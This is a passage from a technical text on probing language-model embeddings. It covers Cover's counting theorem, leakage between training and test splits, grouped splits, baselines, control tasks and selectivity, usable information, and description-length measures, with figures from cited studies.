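The penalty ensures a single solution even when some flat surface classifies every training example correctly. Without it, doubling w and b leaves that surface where it is but pushes every probability closer to 0 or 1, so the loss falls, and doubling again lowers it further. No best set of weights therefore exists for such separable data (Candès and Sur, 2018, *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*), and the fitted probe depends on when the software stops.

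Software can still fail to reach the minimum of a convex loss. EleutherAI got better averaged-state probes with the optimiser LBFGS than with AdamW. A convex problem has only one minimum value, so at least one optimiser must have stopped short of it or been minimising a slightly different loss. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found that the same classifier's accuracy varied by up to about 8% between training runs on a preposition-meaning task. Many differences that papers report as findings are smaller than this.

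Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They divide the training data into, say, five parts. For each candidate λ, they fit a probe on four parts and score it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used once for scoring. They then refit the probe on all the training data with the best λ and score it once on the test data. Too small a λ lets the probe fit chance patterns in the training data, while too large a λ shrinks the weights until every passage gets nearly the same probability.

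The exact value of λ often matters little. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found stable results for every λ tried from 10 to 10,000, with modest declines at 1 and 100,000. However, interpreting these values requires the loss formula, because a λ of 900 on a loss summed over 900 examples is equivalent to a λ of 1 on the average loss. When data are very scarce, fixing λ in advance may be the only option. Tyagi and Heimersheim did this in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) because they had as few as one positive example and could not spare any for validation.

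### How many labellings a flat surface can produce

A probe that classifies every training passage correctly may have learned nothing that holds for other passages. Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 says when this is to be expected. Take n points in d dimensions, in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2ⁿ ways to label the points with two classes. A flat boundary through the origin can produce this many of them:

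C(n, d) = 2 × Σ (n−1 choose k), for k from 0 to d−1

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of n points that some boundary produces, and add a new point. If a boundary producing that labelling can pass exactly through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point in either class, so the old labelling yields two new ones. If none can, it yields only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(n, d−1) of the old labellings yield two. Hence

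C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1)

A single point has two labellings, and applying this rule repeatedly from there gives the sum.

A probe also has a constant b, so its boundary need not pass through the origin. Appending a 1 to every vector turns b into an ordinary weight. The count for a probe in d dimensions is therefore C(n, d+1), provided no d+1 points lie on one hyperplane.

A straight line can produce C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 two-class labellings of four points in the plane, provided no three of the points lie on a line. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings give diagonally opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the other two labellings give the inner point a different label from the rest.

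With 768 dimensions, d+1 is 769. For up to 769 points, the sum includes every term, so it equals 2ⁿ⁻¹ and the count is 2ⁿ, which means a probe can fit every possible labelling. At 1,538 points, the sum covers exactly half of a symmetrical row of terms, so a probe can fit half of all labellings. The share falls abruptly around that number, from more than 99.9% at 1,400 points to less than 0.01% at 1,700.

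A linear probe can separate more randomly labelled points when the classes are unequal in size. Candès and Sur calculate that when 90% of random labels fall in one class, the data remain separable up to about 3.9 points per dimension, or roughly 3,000 points in 768 dimensions.

So with fewer than about 1,500 training passages, perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the label is related to the embeddings, and only weak evidence that the probe will classify new passages correctly. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calls a new point ambiguous if surfaces that fit the training data disagree about its class. By his formula, 96% of new points are ambiguous, averaged over all separable labellings of 1,538 points in 768 dimensions. Cover explicitly leaves out any bunching of points by category, which is present in the books.

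### Forty books instead of 4,000 passages

The random-books task labels whole books, so if each book's passages form a tight cluster, the probe only has to separate 40 cluster centres. Forty centres in general position are far below the limit of 769, so a flat surface can separate them under any of the 1.1 trillion possible labellings, and each passage falls on the same side as its book's centre. A perfect fit to all 4,000 passages would then be much weaker evidence than if a coin toss had labelled each passage separately, in which case fewer than one labelling in 10³⁵⁰ would be separable. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) applies the same idea to language models, counting how many clusters per dimension a flat surface can separate when each cluster gets a random label. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes how to measure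 this by projecting the clusters into fewer and fewer dimensions to find the smallest number in which they are still separable.

A probe can separate the two classes even when the clusters look loose. Suppose the 40 centres each lie at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions, so any two are 1.41 apart. If they are divided into two classes of 20, the best separating surface passes 1/√40 ≈ 0.16 from every centre. If passages scatter around their centre with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of the 768 dimensions, the surface is about three standard deviations away and 99.9% of passages fall on the correct side. Yet a typical passage lies 0.05 × √768 ≈ 1.39 from its own centre, almost as far as the centres are from one another.

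Suppose we split the passages at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Nearly every test passage then has about 80 others from its book in the training data, all with the same label. The probe can score close to 100% by learning which label each book has. That score shows that the embeddings carry linearly decodable information about which of these 40 books a passage comes from. It provides no evidence about the label itself, since the probe would have done as well with any other division of the books.

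A grouped split keeps each book entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The researcher trains on 16 books from each class and tests on the remaining four from each. The labels of unseen books are random, so the expected score is 50%, however well the space separates the books. This split can also be used to check the code, because an average clearly above 50% over many draws would mean that information is leaking from the test data.

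Taking four test books from each class matters because, if the researcher holds out eight of the 40 at random, the classes in the training data are often unequal. Whichever class has more books there has fewer in the test data, so a probe that always guessed the more common training class would average 38% accuracy. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured an extreme version of this bias. When they left out one example at a time from random data, logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.23. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When researchers use leave-one-out cross-validation to choose λ, the same bias favours penalties that are too weak, because a strongly penalised probe relies more on the overall class proportions.

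A grouped score is also much noisier than one would expect from the number of passages. If the probe puts every passage of a book in the same class, 800 test passages from eight books amount to eight guesses, and a probe with no information gets six or more right 14% of the time. Repeating the split many times with different test books reduces this noise. Confidence intervals should also treat each group as one observation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which probes for correct answers, resamples whole questions for this reason. Earlier published results by the same author were inflated by a split that put answers to the same question in both the training and test sets.

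For a meaningful label such as fiction, the grouped score is the relevant one, because only features that the training books share with new books can raise it. The gap between the two splits can be large. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested hallucination detectors on questions about scientists, with several questions per person. For a small multilayer probe, AUROC on three models fell from 0.90, 0.87 and 0.86 with a random split to 0.77, 0.68 and 0.71 when all questions about a person were on the same side of the split. Another method in the paper lost at most 0.03, so leakage does not inflate every score equally.

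A random split of positions sometimes gives nearly the same score as a test on entirely different sequences. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) compared the two, using probes to predict a quantity that changes slowly along a sequence. The probe explained 98.6% of the variance with the random split and 97.6% on different sequences. However, only splits stricter than the random one revealed that, for one process, the fit got steadily worse as a parameter increased.

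The data should be split by whatever the claim is about, so that all texts by one author, or all pages from one website, fall on the same side of the split. The folds used to choose λ and the layer need the same grouping, or they will favour settings that help the probe recognise books in its training data.

### Accuracy far below chance

Leakage can also push a score below 50%. In a 2024 experiment on Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, some linear probes did much worse than guessing. The data were about 1,500 statements about where cities are, and the negation of each. For example, "The city of Chicago is in Madagascar" is false, and its negation, "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar", is true. The experimenter drew 80% of the statements and 80% of the negations for training without keeping the pairs together.

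The two members of a pair are almost the same text with opposite labels. A probe that responds to "Chicago" and "Madagascar" but not to "not" will give a test statement the label of its partner in the training data, which is always wrong. If each test statement has an 80% chance of having its partner in the training data, and the probe guesses at random when it doesn't, the probe would score 10%. Single words have the same effect. Each word appears equally often in true and false statements overall, so if "India" occurs mostly in true statements in the training data, it must occur mostly in false ones in the test data. The experimenter accepted this explanation, and the very low scores disappeared with a larger dataset that was not built from such pairs.

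*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) measured the effect directly. Its examples also come in near-identical pairs with opposite labels. A probe at layer 8 scored 24.4% when the split ignored the pairs and 56% when it kept them together. Reversing the first probe's predictions would give 75.6%, but that score would also be an artifact of the split. The best layer reached about 88%, and a researcher choosing a layer by its scores on the leaky split could easily have missed it.

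Leakage between training and test data easily goes unnoticed. *PRISM* (2026) audited the released code of a published probe with a reported accuracy of 95.1% and found that 676 of 1,370 test examples were paired with an example in the training data. This leakage was probably not the main reason for the high score, since a simple classifier given only the words reached 96.5% on the original split and 96.0% on the auditors' repaired split.

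### How much data a probe needs

Probes often learn from surprisingly few examples, given Cover's count. Buckmann and Hill's penalised probes, trained on vectors of 4,096 dimensions, averaged 69% accuracy over 17 text-classification tasks with 10 training examples, 80% with 100 and 83% with 400. They attribute this to strong correlations between the dimensions, which mean that the texts effectively vary along far fewer directions. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, probes trained on 90 examples reached an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.89 across six models, and those trained on 900 reached between 0.89 and 0.96.

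The variety of the examples can matter more than their number. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 artificial conversations. With prompts that described the kinds of conversation in the test, probes for high-stakes situations stopped improving at 110 to 170 examples, while probes for whether a reply follows instructions needed 350 or more. Yet when training and test conversations were of the same kind, about 7 to 11 examples were enough for half of the possible improvement for every concept. The concepts differed in how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked on other kinds, with an AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations and 0.80 for instruction-following. If books behave like kinds of conversation, which someone would have to test, ten more books will often improve a probe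 more than another thousand passages from the same 40.

When one class is rare, extra examples of the other still help. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes with 1 to 10 spam emails, and their five best probes gained 0.045 in AUROC on average when the training set included 1,750 ordinary emails instead of only as many as there were spam emails. They point out, however, that spam is easy to detect.

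Testing can require more data than training. For an observed accuracy of 75%, Buckmann and Hill give a 95% confidence interval 36 points wide with 25 test examples, 18 points with 100 and 11 points with 250. These widths are valid only if the examples are independent, so for the books, the sample size is the number of books.

*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tries to calculate how much training data is needed to tell two probes apart. Its formula bounds how far a fitted probe can fall short of the best possible one. For a 4,096-dimensional space, the formula gives about 40,000 examples to keep the shortfall within 5 points. But the calculation undercounts the possible probes, because it multiplies the number of weights by the 2³² values each can take. The correct count for 4,097 independent weights is (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷. With that count, the formula gives about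 73 million examples, far more than probes need in practice, so it isn't a useful guide to dataset size. The paper also proposes a sounder method, which is to run a small pilot study and then simulate repeated test samples to see how often a difference of the observed size would be statistically significant, aiming for at least 80% of the time.

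## Baselines that give a probe's accuracy its meaning

A probe that decides whether two phrases refer to the same thing can score 78% without learning anything from the embeddings. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested three kinds of probe on GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random weights. On the copy, all three scored 78.33%, the same as always guessing the more common answer. On the trained model, logistic regression scored 81.21%, which is only 3 points above that baseline, though 31 points above a coin toss.

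A baseline is the score that a less interesting explanation could account for on its own. Beating it is evidence against only that explanation, so most studies need several baselines.

### Constant guesses and shuffled labels

The majority-class baseline, which always guesses the most common class, accounts only for unequal class sizes. Beating it shows only that the probe uses some feature that correlates with the label. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, also accounts for unequal class sizes, since always guessing the same one of two classes scores 50% however common that class is.

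A probe with no information can still beat this baseline by luck, especially if the researcher tried many layers and kept the best. To find out how much luck is worth, the researcher shuffles the labels, reruns the whole procedure, and repeats this many times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffled runs)

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. If the real analysis picked the best of 24 layers, each shuffled run must also pick its best layer.

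Each shuffled run must also fit a new probe. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) compared this with the common shortcut of keeping the fitted probe and resampling only the test items. On simulated data with no real effect and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the shortcut produced false alarms in up to 8.7% of runs. Refitting on shuffled labels kept the rate at 2.0% to 2.5%.

Whether the researcher shuffles the labels of passages or of whole books matters as much. In the random-books task, a probe tested on a random split of passages scores close to 100%. That result looks overwhelming if the researcher shuffles the labels of individual passages, because the shuffled runs score about 50%. But when the researcher shuffles the labels of whole books, the shuffled runs also score close to 100%, so the real result looks ordinary. The second comparison is the useful one because the task assigns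 labels to books.

### An untrained copy of the model

On part-of-speech tagging, a multilayer probe scored 94.0% on the trained GPT-2 and 47.9% on a copy with random weights, so training contributed 46 points. Guessing the same tag every time scored 12.6%. The probe did better than that on the random copy because the copy still gives each word its own vector, and its layers mix these vectors without completely erasing them. The probe can therefore learn which tag usually goes with each word.

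The gap between a trained model and an untrained baseline depends on which weights are randomised. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the word vectors alone scored 91.3% at part-of-speech tagging. With random layers on top, it scored 95.7%, and with trained layers 97.8%. So 4.4 of the 6.5 points gained from context came from mixing in neighbouring words with random weights. A paper that reports an "untrained baseline" needs to specify which weights were randomised.

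If a probe is more accurate on the trained model than on an untrained copy, the architecture and the input words alone cannot explain its accuracy. Training may have taught the model parts of speech, or it may only have made the surrounding words easier to recover.

Results like 95.7% against 97.8% led many researchers to suspect that probes learn their tasks from scratch. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, attribute much of the problem to the test data. In the 17 datasets they examined, many test items also occur in the training data, so a probe can answer them from memory. By their count, this is true of 97% of the part-of-speech items in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated newspaper text. When they removed those items, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 14% on BERT and by 62% on a random copy of BERT.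 For names of people, places and organisations in another dataset, the drops were 5% and 29%.

They define the removed items as those that occur in training with only one label. The 97% figure seems too high for that, because many common English words take several tags. It is probably closer to the share of test words that occur in training at all. If so, the filtered test consists mainly of words that are absent from training, and a random network is little help to the probe on those. The pattern also has exceptions. When the task was to detect whether two words in the Treebank are grammatically linked, BERT's accuracy fell more than the random copy's (6.5% against 4.8%).

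### Simpler readers of the same text

A classifier that receives only word counts, or counts of short character sequences (character n-grams), doesn't use the language model. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model computed anything. The word-only classifier that reached 96.5% in PRISM's audit is a baseline of this kind. A probe that does better than the baseline has used information missing from the counts, but that information might be word order or the similarity of synonyms rather than the property the researcher had in mind.

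A badly fitted baseline flatters the probe. Braun's study concerns benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. The idea is to train a probe to separate suspect questions from questions the model can't have seen. But any two sets of questions differ somewhat as text, so Braun also trains a classifier on everything about the text that needs no help from the model under test:

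- the average of the word vectors before the first layer
- character sequences of three to five characters
- simple counts, such as length and the share of digits
- the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text

Subtracting the baseline classifier's accuracy from the probe's can produce false alarms when the baseline has too many features. In simulations without contamination, this difference raised a false alarm 3% of the time when the baseline had 96 features, as many as the simulated embeddings, and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. A larger feature set is harder to fit with a few hundred items, so the baseline's accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the difference grew. Character sequences easily produce thousands of features, so a researcher who adds them to be thorough may weaken the baseline.

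Braun's remedy is to compare layers with one another. Braun subtracts the same baseline at every layer, so it cancels if the layer weights add up to zero. A second correction measures how well a probe separates two groups of unseen questions at each layer, and subtracts that pattern. On real models, this correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled-label scores it was supposed to improve. A baseline is itself an estimate, so the comparison should include its error. Doing so raised one result's p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The study did not detect contamination, even in models contaminated on purpose.

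A smaller language model is a stronger baseline than any set of counts. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave 100 requests for messages with an unsuitable tone or emphasis to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The model asked for clarification in 42 cases and responded in another way, nearly always with an answer, in the other 58. A linear probe used the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, to predict whether it would ask for clarification. The probe's balanced accuracy peaked at 0.866, and from layer 16 onward it beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels.

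Shuffling the labels rules out luck, but it does not establish whether the probe detects a decision by the model or an ambiguous request. Jalal-Kamali therefore trained the same kind of probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that read the same prompts but had not produced the responses. This probe reached 0.72, so about three fifths of the 70B probe's advantage over chance could be obtained without access to the model that produced the responses.

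The remaining gap of about 14 points is harder to interpret. Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that a larger model also encodes the prompt in more detail, and with 100 prompts each score has a standard error of roughly 4 points. A different model of about 70 billion parameters would be a better comparison, because it would encode the prompts equally well but differ in when it asks. The paper has stronger evidence from changing the hidden states, but that evidence concerns what the model uses.

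### Control tasks

All these baselines change the classifier's input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, changed the labels instead, to test whether a probe that is good at part-of-speech tagging has found grammar in the embeddings or has memorised a tag for each word.

Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag. The draw follows the frequencies of the 45 real tags, so common tags remain common. If "run" draws the tag for adjectives, then every occurrence of "run" counts as an adjective, whatever the sentence. The tag of one word provides no information about the tag of another, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and remembering its tag. The best possible score is the share of test tokens whose word occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang then define

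selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo above its word vectors:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

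The large multilayer probe gains 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 on the meaningless one. Even the linear probe memorises a great deal. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers accuracy on the real task and makes memorising much harder. Dropout, which randomly sets some of the probe's inputs to zero during training, was the usual way to keep probes simple. It did not help the multilayer probe, whose selectivity fell to 4.1.

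They also built a control for the task of predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules, so that it always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A multilayer probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7.

The random-books task is a control task with books in place of words. Suppose a probe separates fiction from other books with 98% accuracy on a random split of passages. If it also scores about 98% when each book has a random class, its selectivity is about zero, and it may only be recognising books. The control doesn't work with a grouped split, because every probe scores 50% on it. Control tasks are therefore most useful when the training and test data have to share words, books or other units. If the researcher can keep the units apart,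 a grouped split deals with memorising more directly.

### What selectivity gets wrong

Li and colleagues probed GPT-2 without a separate classifier. They wrote each tagging problem as text, placed a sequence of vectors (a prefix) before it, and trained only the prefix so that the model's next-token prediction would give the answer.

| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, control | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real tags |
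|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with a prefix | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% |
| Logistic regression | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% |

Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three methods because it learned the random tags best. But it is clearly the best when judged by the untrained baseline, since its accuracy on a random network is barely above the 12.58% achieved by a constant guess. Both measures are supposed to detect a method that learns the task by itself, but they identify different methods.

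Li and colleagues traced the conflict to an assumption in the control task. Hewitt and Liang had argued that only the probe can learn random tags, since the embeddings can't contain them. But the probe has to identify a word before it can assign its tag, and the embeddings affect how easily it can do that. On the random GPT-2, control accuracy fell from 69.58% to 45.71% for the multilayer probe and from 74.48% to 7.66% for prompting. A high control score can therefore mean that the probe is powerful or that the model's embeddings make words easy to identify.

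This is a serious objection to using selectivity to rank methods, though the experiment does not show that prompting is the better probe. A prefix works through the model's own layers, so it may simply be too hard to train through a random network, which would produce the same 13.14%. Li and colleagues say they do not know why prompting fails with a random network. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* had argued two years earlier that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls, both in theory and in experiments, but they were not interchangeable here.

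The same ambiguity affects comparisons between layers. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear part-of-speech probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The second layer may be more selective because it represents parts of speech better, or just because it holds less information about word identity.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to penalising memorisation at all. They argue that knowing a language includes remembering facts about individual words. The control task is also less ambiguous than the real one, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets only one random tag. They point out that a lookup table with no trained weights solves the control task as well as possible.

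The control task measures only how well this probe, with these embeddings and this much data, can attach arbitrary labels to words. If the probe scores about as well on the control task as on the real one, it may have memorised the real labels. If it scores far lower on the control task, it did not succeed on the real task by learning thousands of unrelated word-label pairs. It may still have learned a tag for each word, because real tags are easier to learn than random ones when words with the same tag have similar vectors.

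### Fitting the control to the shortcut

A control for word identity is of little use when a probe's likely shortcut is something else. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted the method to position. They let two models reason step by step and saved the hidden state at each token. They then inserted each state into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it did not, and trained a linear probe to predict this label from the state.

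States from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along a token is. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls. One gives all states at the same position a single random label, as Hewitt and Liang did with words. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so that every position keeps its success rate and nothing else survives. They used AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5, and averaged over 25 tasks:

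| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The last row is more useful than the one above it because it shows directly that the success rates of the positions can raise a score above guessing by about 0.05 or less, which can't account for a score of 0.8. The row above it measures how well a probe could exploit position if the labels depended on nothing else. The controls also showed that the probe for Qwen failed on questions about causes, where it scored 0.524, slightly less than its score on random position labels.

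Neither control accounts for differences between questions. If some kinds of question have many more recovering states than others, a probe could detect the kind of question and predict "recovering" for the whole chain. Shuffling the labels within each question would preserve that question's success rate and show how much accuracy a probe can get this way.

### Neighbouring words

A probe that receives only one token's vector can also use information about the surrounding words. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained probes to identify a token's neighbors from only its BERT vector, out of a vocabulary of 8,282. At the best layer for each position, the probes correctly identified the next word 62.3% of the time, the previous word 51.2%, words two steps away 24.2%, and words three steps away 14.7%. With vectors from before the first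 layer, which contain no context, accuracy was between 6% and 12%.

A probe could work out grammar for itself from information about neighbouring words in a vector. If the vector for "run" encodes that the previous word was "a", the probe can learn that this combination means a noun, even if the model doesn't represent nouns at all. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis, and they argue that none of the usual baselines can reject it. Neighbouring words don't help a probe predict random labels, and context-free word vectors don't encode neighbouring words. An untrained network does encode them, but a trained one may preserve them in a form that is easier for the probe to read.

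They doubt that any baseline could settle the matter while the model is poorly understood, which seems too pessimistic for many practical purposes. A researcher can train the same probe on the context-free vectors of the token and its three neighbours on each side. If this probe does as well as the one trained on the BERT vector, nearby words are enough to explain the result. If the BERT probe does much better, it has used something beyond them, possibly words further away.

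### Why "is it encoded?" has a trivial answer

The context-only hypothesis leads to a more general problem. If a probe may compute the label from whatever text the vector preserves, then the vector "contains" everything that the text determines. Pimentel and colleagues made this argument precise. Write T for the label, S for the text and R for its embeddings. The information that the embeddings hold about the label is

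I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the embeddings and can make perfect use of them. The argument has three steps:

1. The model computes R from S by a fixed rule. Processing can't add information about the label, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
2. If no two texts have the same embeddings, some function turns the embeddings back into the text. The same principle then gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).
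3. So I(T; R) = I(T; S).

Step 2 makes the mild assumption that every text gets its own vector. There are only countably many texts, while the possible vectors form a continuum, so two texts are extremely unlikely to share a vector if we ignore rounding. In the running example, a lookup table can return each passage from its vector as long as the 4,000 vectors are all different. The argument doesn't depend on training, so a network with random weights contains exactly as much information about fiction, grammar or sarcasm as the best model, provided it also gives every text its own vector.

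Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show how far practice is from this ideal. They compared BERT's vector for a word in its sentence with a fastText vector for the same word out of context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech starts at 3.61 bits. BERT's vector reduced it to 0.23 bits and the fastText vector to 0.39, so context accounted for 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. In Finnish, BERT's vector left 0.25 bits and the fastText vector 0.19, which would mean that context made the part of speech less certain.

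This is impossible by their own theorem, because BERT's vector determines the word and therefore the word's fastText vector. They got negative values in six of eleven languages, even though they trained 50 multilayer probes for each estimate and kept the best, because the probes could not learn from the available data to extract everything in BERT's vectors. BERT did better in every language, by up to 12%, on naming the grammatical relation between two words, a task that depends more on the sentence.

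Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop asking whether information is present and find a rigorous way to measure how easy it is to extract. The mutual information I(T; R) can't measure ease of extraction, because it includes everything a probe with unlimited ability could extract.

### Usable information

One way to measure ease is to limit the reader. Mao and colleagues credit Xu and colleagues with the definition of predictive V-information, where V is the set of probes that the researcher allows, such as all linear ones. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average of −log₂ p that any probe in V can achieve on new data, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. The usable information is then

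I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term is for a probe that gets no input and can use only the class frequencies. For two equally common classes, it is 1 bit. If the best linear probe always gives the correct label a probability of 0.88, it needs −log₂ 0.88 ≈ 0.18 bits, so linear probes can use the other 0.82 bits.

Unlike ordinary information, usable information can grow from one layer to the next, because computation can put a property into a form that a limited probe can use. The nested shells of short and long sentences from earlier hold no usable information about length for linear probes, but up to 1 bit for multilayer ones. If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary information and gives the trivial answer again. A result such as "the embeddings contain 0.82 bits about dialogue" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies V,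 in this case by adding "for a linear probe".

Researchers estimate H_V from the loss of a fitted probe on test data. The fitted probe is rarely the best in its class. Sampling error aside, this makes the estimate of usable information too low, especially when training data are scarce.

### Conditional probing

Researchers usually subtract a baseline's score from the probe's, but the difference can hide what the embeddings add. Suppose a researcher predicts whether a passage is fiction, starting from 1 bit of uncertainty. Word counts alone leave 0.4 bits, as do the embeddings alone, so the difference is zero. But a probe that receives both leaves only 0.1 bits, which means the embeddings and the word counts each hold 0.3 bits that the other lacks.

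Conditional probing, which Mao and colleagues attribute to Hewitt and colleagues (2021), measures this contribution directly. With B for the baseline features and R for the embeddings, it computes

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

In the example this is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 bits. The example is realistic, since Kunz and Kuhlmann found that a word is easiest to recover before BERT's first layer and mostly gets harder to recover after that. A higher layer can therefore gain information about context while losing some about the word itself, and the two changes can cancel in a plain comparison of scores.

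The two probes in the formula have different numbers of inputs, so the problem in Braun's simulations occurs here too. With little data, the 768 additional inputs can make the joint probe worse even if they are informative. A simple precaution is to also give the baseline probe 768 additional inputs, taken from the embeddings of randomly chosen other passages.

### Counting bits

Voita and Titov measure how easy labels are to learn from embeddings by how few bits are needed to transmit them. They imagine a sender who has the embeddings and the labels, and a receiver who has only the embeddings. If both have the same probe, the sender needs −log₂ p bits to transmit a label to which the probe gives probability p. But they start without a probe, so they have to train one as the labels are sent.

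In the online coding version, the sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe, using log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels, and the description length is the total number of bits sent.

Take 1,000 passages with two equally common classes, and compare a label that is easy to learn with a harder one. The bits per label are invented, but the sums show how the method works:

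| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Easy: bits per label | Easy: bits | Hard: bits per label | Hard: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–125 | nothing | 1.00 | 125 | 1.00 | 125 |
| 126–250 | 125 labels | 0.60 | 75 | 0.96 | 120 |
| 251–500 | 250 labels | 0.40 | 100 | 0.80 | 200 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 labels | 0.20 | 100 | 0.40 | 200 |
| Total | | | 400 | | 645 |

A code length of 0.60 bits means the probe typically gives the correct label a probability of 0.66, and a code length of 0.20 bits means 0.87. Sending the labels without a probe would take 1,000 bits, so the easy label compresses by a factor of 2.5 and the hard one by about 1.6. With labels chosen by a coin toss for each passage, the total would be 1,000 bits or more. After training on all 1,000 passages, the two probes might well reach the same accuracy, in which case accuracy alone would not show the difference in compression.

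Voita and Titov also used a second code, which transmits the probe's weights explicitly and uses more bits for more precise weights, and got similar results. They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's data and control task, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Yet the online code needed 302,000 bits for the random tags and only 173,000 for the real ones. One layer up, it needed 515,000 bits for the random tags and 96,000 for the real ones. The probe can learn the random tags, but it needs far more data to do so.

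Description length was also more stable than accuracy. With eight of the ten probe sizes tried on the word vectors, accuracy was higher on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags never had the shorter description length. It widens the gap between a trained model and an untrained one, too. The trained ELMo layer scored 97.8% and needed 192,000 bits, while the randomised layer scored 95.7% and needed 294,000 bits.

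A short description is not evidence of which property the probe has learned, because an easy shortcut compresses the labels just as well as the intended property does. Ray Choudhury and Kalra add that ordinary linear probes also distinguish trained models from random ones once the memorisable test items are removed, so they don't consider description length inherently better.

The result also depends on the order in which the sender transmits the labels. In the random-books task with shuffled passages, the first 125 include about three from each book. The probe can already recognise most books by then, so the remaining labels take few bits to send. If each block instead consists of books that the probe has not been trained on, it can't predict their labels better than chance, and every passage takes about 1 bit or more on average. In either order, the labelling contains little to learn. There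 are 138 billion ways to choose the 20 books, so someone who knows which passages come from the same book can specify all 4,000 labels in 38 bits.

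## Comparing probes across tasks, layers and models

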